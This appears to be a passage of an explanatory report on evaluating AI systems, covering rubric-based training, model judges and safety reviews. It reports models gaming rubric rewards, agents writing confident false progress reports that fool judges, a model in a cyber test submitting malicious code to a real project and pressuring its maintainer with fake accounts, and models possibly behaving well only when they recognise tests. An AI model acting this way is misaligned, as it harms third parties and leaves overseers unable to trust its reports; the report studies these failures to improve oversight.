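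The weights assigned to criteria can also be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics written by human experts for two benchmarks of professional and technical work. They asked a panel of five whether each criterion was essential, and could compare the answers with the weights in 48 of the rubrics. In 10 of these, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to have more weight.

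GPT-5.5 invented the panel's five specialists for each task, such as a cardiologist and the medical director of an ambulance service, and gave their opinions. The ten rubrics therefore conflict with a model's idea of what experts think, and the real experts who wrote them may have been right. Some of these conflicts could also be due to chance. The average correlation between weights and opinions was only 0.195, and the correlation for a rubric with a dozen criteria can easily come out slightly negative.

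Another of their results depends less on the panel. In an average rubric, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would keep about 95% of the score. This happens because the designer divides the weight among many items, regardless of who decides which of them are essential.

A total score can hide a decline in one important quality even when nobody is using that total to train a model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used model judges to rate conversations in which 49 models offered emotional support. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average over nine qualities fell by 0.32 points out of 10. The score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44, which accounts for 0.27 points of the fall in the average. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem more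 than restored that score. On conversations between people, the judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings, and a lower one after a full correction for ties. Human raters agree with one another hardly any better about such conversations.

### What rubric training has improved

The experiments that exposed these faults also show gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised the smaller model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, with the biggest gain on a writing benchmark, from 49.2 to 64.6. Most of the seven rely on a model judge, and several use rubrics, so they could share the reward's faults. Two have fixed correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the smaller model rose from 41.1 to 44.7 and the larger from 42.9 to 49.8. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, the smaller model fell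 from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger hardly changed. The GPQA-Diamond gains are encouraging but uncertain, since three training runs of the smaller model ended between 39.4 and 48.0.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to follow complicated instructions, using rubrics with about seven expert-written criteria each. Its score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. The largest gains were on style, phrasing and format, where adding material presumably does little to raise the score. The improvement is modest, and the researchers picked the best of ten versions of the model using the same questions on which they reported the gain. When another judge graded fresh answers, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

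Rubrics also seem to work better for choosing examples than for scoring a model's own attempts. RubricHub supplies sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. A model trained to imitate these answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. The comparison is imperfect because the sample answers may have been better than anything the small model could write. But picking the best of six answers gives much less opportunity to exploit a rubric's weaknesses than hundreds of training steps do.

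These results support using rubrics when there would otherwise be no training signal, but not taking a rising reward as evidence that a model is improving. Developers need to test the model from time to time against something it has not been trained on, preferably people's judgement.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to stop training before the answers get worse, but the reward doesn't show when that will happen. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Asking the panel repeatedly is expensive, so they devised a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric while it answers questions, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

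In tests of the signal, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric. The version trained under GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without it. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so a good part of its training must have been learning to guess what they would require.

Another repair makes the reward less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no stock phrase earns credit every time. Without this change, a stronger judge's score for a medical model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores improved much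 less, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from the method. The later decline became smaller but did not disappear.

Rubrics can also change during training. At the end of each stage, Fan and Yoon use the model's latest answers to clarify vague criteria and give more weight to requirements the model often fails. Their judge must also confirm that an answer contains what a criterion requires. Compared with training under a fixed judge, the full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. The method also includes a second reward, based on whether a small model can answer factual questions after reading the answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from revising the rubrics.

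Finding a rubric's gaps takes less effort before training begins. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model looks for bad answers that satisfy every criterion, and another revises the rubric until those answers fail. One such answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, an error the original rubric missed because it checked only the capital. *Rubric Armor* tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair already marked as better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question identified the better answer in 70% of pairs, and the revised rubrics did so in 77%. So rubric scores can agree fairly well with overall preferences, at least when the answers don't come from a model trained to score well on the rubric.

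*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests putting some overall judgement back into the reward. Adding one heavily weighted criterion to the ordinary list, for whether the answer is direct, suitably limited in scope and adapted to the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to about 34. This was nearly as large a gain as regrouping all the other criteria produced. Adding the same criterion to the rewritten groups brought appropriateness to about 43, the best result of any reward tested in medicine, but still 11 points below the starting model.

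## Written reasons and activity logs in AI evaluation

A model judge that grades an answer against a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, usually with a short written reason. If it is grading an agent, which carries out a task in several steps, a log also records what the agent did. The verdicts, reasons and logs are all evaluation traces, like the ticks on a surgical team's form.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a room at a hot spring from 30 March to 2 April, with breakfast and dinner. A developer can see from the judge's verdicts which of these requirements the booking failed to meet. The judge is accountable because it gives reasons, which anyone who disagrees with a verdict can dispute. An auditor can use the log to reconstruct which dates the agent clicked.

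People may rely on a score, a written reason or an activity log instead of checking the booking, and so miss that the hotel has no reservation. A developer may report that the agent met 90% of the criteria without opening any of the confirmations, or may accept a verdict because the written reason sounds sensible. An auditor may conclude that the agent booked the room because a booking appears in the last line of the log.

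### Whether a judge's reasons explain its score

Early supporters of model judges saw written reasons as an advantage, because people who label data seldom explain their labels. Several studies also found that a judge's scores are closer to people's when the judge writes out its reasoning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of these studies checked whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they describe what produced the score. Some did not assess the explanations at all, and others assessed only whether they were coherent or stable. Coherence and stability establish face validity, which means that the results look plausible. Writing reasons may help a judge notice more of an answer, but the score may still depend partly on something missing from the reasons, such as the answer's length.

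One way to test an explanation is to change something it doesn't mention and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model judge compares 100 pairs of answers, then compares them again with the order within each pair reversed, and in 30 pairs it prefers whichever answer comes first. For each of those 30 pairs, it will have given reasons for preferring A and then reasons for preferring B, presumably about accuracy or clarity, though neither answer changed. A reader could not tell from these reasons that the order decided the verdict.

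Chehbouni and colleagues cite many experiments of this kind. Model judges favoured answers because of their position or length, and favoured recognisable names over anonymous labels. Adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could lead a judge to classify it as harmless. In the worst case, Eiras and colleagues got a safety judge to pass up to 100% of harmful outputs by making small changes to them, but this result is little evidence of how a typical judge behaves. These experiments tested verdicts, not reasons, so they show only that an explanation based on the content of the text would have been incomplete. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, judges still credited answers after the required content was removed, which suggests that newer judges have similar faults.

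The verdicts on separate criteria may also be less independent than they look. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. A low mark for fluency may therefore reflect poor relevance, and a developer who trusts it will fix the wrong thing. Testing theorists call this failure to distinguish between qualities a lack of discriminant validity.

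Researchers have usually defended model judges by showing that their scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and use SummEval, a widely used collection of human-rated summaries, as an example. The original raters judged fluency by whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written, and compared five summaries at a time. One later study gave its model judge a definition that also covered word choice and sentence structure. Another asked which summary was more fluent without defining the word. The rating scales differed too, with some going up to 10 or 100 instead of 5. The judges were all supposed to measure the same construct as the original raters, but these differences make it hard to say what a correlation between the judges' scores and the raters' means.

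*Neither Valid nor Reliable* is a position paper with no new experiments, but later results support part of its case. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models wrote reasoning and a score for each criterion. When the models used rubrics written by people, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on two collections of conversational answers, around 0.5 on SummEval, and below 0.3 on summaries of biomedical papers. GPT-4o also scored the biomedical summaries using criteria it had written itself, and its scores with and without worked examples agreed 92% of the time. For the other four models, the agreement was between 41% and 70%. A judge can therefore be consistent on material where model scores correlate only weakly with human scores. Every score came with written reasoning, so a reader could not use the presence of reasoning to tell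 which scores to trust.

A reason can help a developer find errors even if it isn't faithful. If a judge writes that an answer includes no question about where the patient lives, the developer can check by reading the answer, whether or not that observation produced the score. Accountability requires a faithful reason, because someone whose job application a model judge has rejected wants to know what would have changed the verdict, and she can't learn that from a plausible reason that had no influence on it. People's explanations of their own judgements may also be rationalisations, so a school that takes an appeal seriously has someone mark the essay again instead of rereading the first marker's comments.

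### Whether a log shows what an agent achieved

An agent's log usually mixes two kinds of entry. Some record the agent's actions and their results, such as a click on a date and a screenshot of the calendar. Others contain the agent's written reasoning about what it is doing and how well the task is going. A judge that relies on the reasoning depends on the agent's own account of its work, much as a hospital depends on its nurses' account when it relies on the boxes they tick.

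*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much an agent's written reasoning influences model judges. The researchers took 800 logs of agents attempting tasks on websites and rewrote the reasoning but left every action and screenshot unchanged, so any difference in the verdict came from the rewriting. In one example, a hot spring booking, the agent clicked 31 March instead of 30 March, and the judge correctly failed it for choosing the wrong date. After the researchers changed the reasoning to claim that the site had confirmed the right date, the judge passed the attempt and wrote that the agent had applied the required filters correctly. Both the verdict and the stated reason were now wrong, although the log still contained the evidence that contradicted them.

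Altered logs could mislead all nine judges to some degree. When logs included false reports of progress, the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at interpreting images were harder to mislead. A judge's accuracy on unaltered logs did not predict how easily altered ones would mislead it, so a developer who tested a judge only on unaltered logs would have missed the weakness.

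The researchers also ran two versions of one agent on 50 tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two versions succeeded almost equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident one's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the rise in false passes from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. But judges that were harder to mislead often also rejected more of the attempts that had succeeded. The researchers produced the misleading text deliberately, and all nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how often current agents describe failures as successes or how often such descriptions mislead current judges. It does give developers a reason not to train an agent on such a judge's verdicts, since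 the training would reward any exaggeration.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping as evidence. GPT-5.2's reasoning, for example, showed OpenAI that the model was relying on memory for a SWE-bench problem, which could not be seen from its passing score. A statement that reveals a shortcut is usually better evidence than a report of success, because an agent that writes confidently may report success whether or not it succeeded, but a judge is unlikely to reward it for writing that it already knew the answer.

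Activity logs have exposed more serious faults. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organisations. The institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A score that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would not have distinguished these runs from the others.

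A log shows what a model did but not necessarily why. One possible explanation for the attacks was that the model took its target to be part of the simulation. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions. The same method of changing one thing and observing the result could test whether a judge's reasons explain its score.

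Logs are useful only if somebody reads the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, the organisation that had asked maintainers to review AI patches.

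Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the method works, but four cases are too few to show how well. A search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four with a probability of

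0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find. The company's statement that there were no others therefore depends on how well a model judge reads logs. People couldn't read all 9.2 million transcripts, but they could check a random sample of those that Claude cleared.

### METR's review of a safety report

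Developers also publish long documents as evidence that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a low rating to the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the previous rating was "very low". It also reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so its record had overstated the protection in place.

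Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. Four further claims support the "very unlikely" judgement, but two of them conclude only that such misalignment is "unlikely" and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same cause. One possible common cause, which the document lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass many different tests.

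Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

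A model's risk of causing a catastrophe may be rated "low" because the model is unable to cause one, because it has no tendency to, or because something would stop it. How long the rating remains valid depends on the reason. If the model is safe because it lacks the ability, the rating expires as soon as a more capable model arrives, but someone who has read only the rating will not know that. Similarly, a healthy patient may survive a minor operation after a time-out in which nobody spoke, but the form gives no grounds for confidence in the next operation.

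The doubt about the methods shows why a correct conclusion can have a weak record behind it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a risk is low before opening a report that rates it as low. If the risk really is low, the company's methods would lead to that rating 99% of the time. If the risk is high, they would still lead to it 80% of the time, because they would usually miss the problem. After reading the report, the reader should be

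(0.90 × 0.99) ÷ (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 92%

sure. The report has added two points, even though its conclusion is probably true. If the methods would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same rating would justify about 99% confidence. These figures are invented, but the comparison explains how reviewers can agree with a conclusion and still reject the document as proof of it. Anyone who cites the review as METR's endorsement of Anthropic's safeguards has kept the verdict and dropped the reasons.

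Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Like the auditors Power described, they were inspecting an organisation's account of its own controls. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team broader, "employee-like access". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning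 threshold.

METR gained better access to evidence, but the public did not see all of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers must now trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust the company's, although METR has less reason to want a favourable answer.

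Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing companies' claims about risk, because those claims are not standardised or easy to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught a model to do well on them. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure, but this gives little reassurance if nobody knows whether the procedure would reveal the danger. While the methods are this immature, evaluators have to rely on expert judgement, which outsiders can examine only if they know what it is based on. METR disclosed some of this by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.
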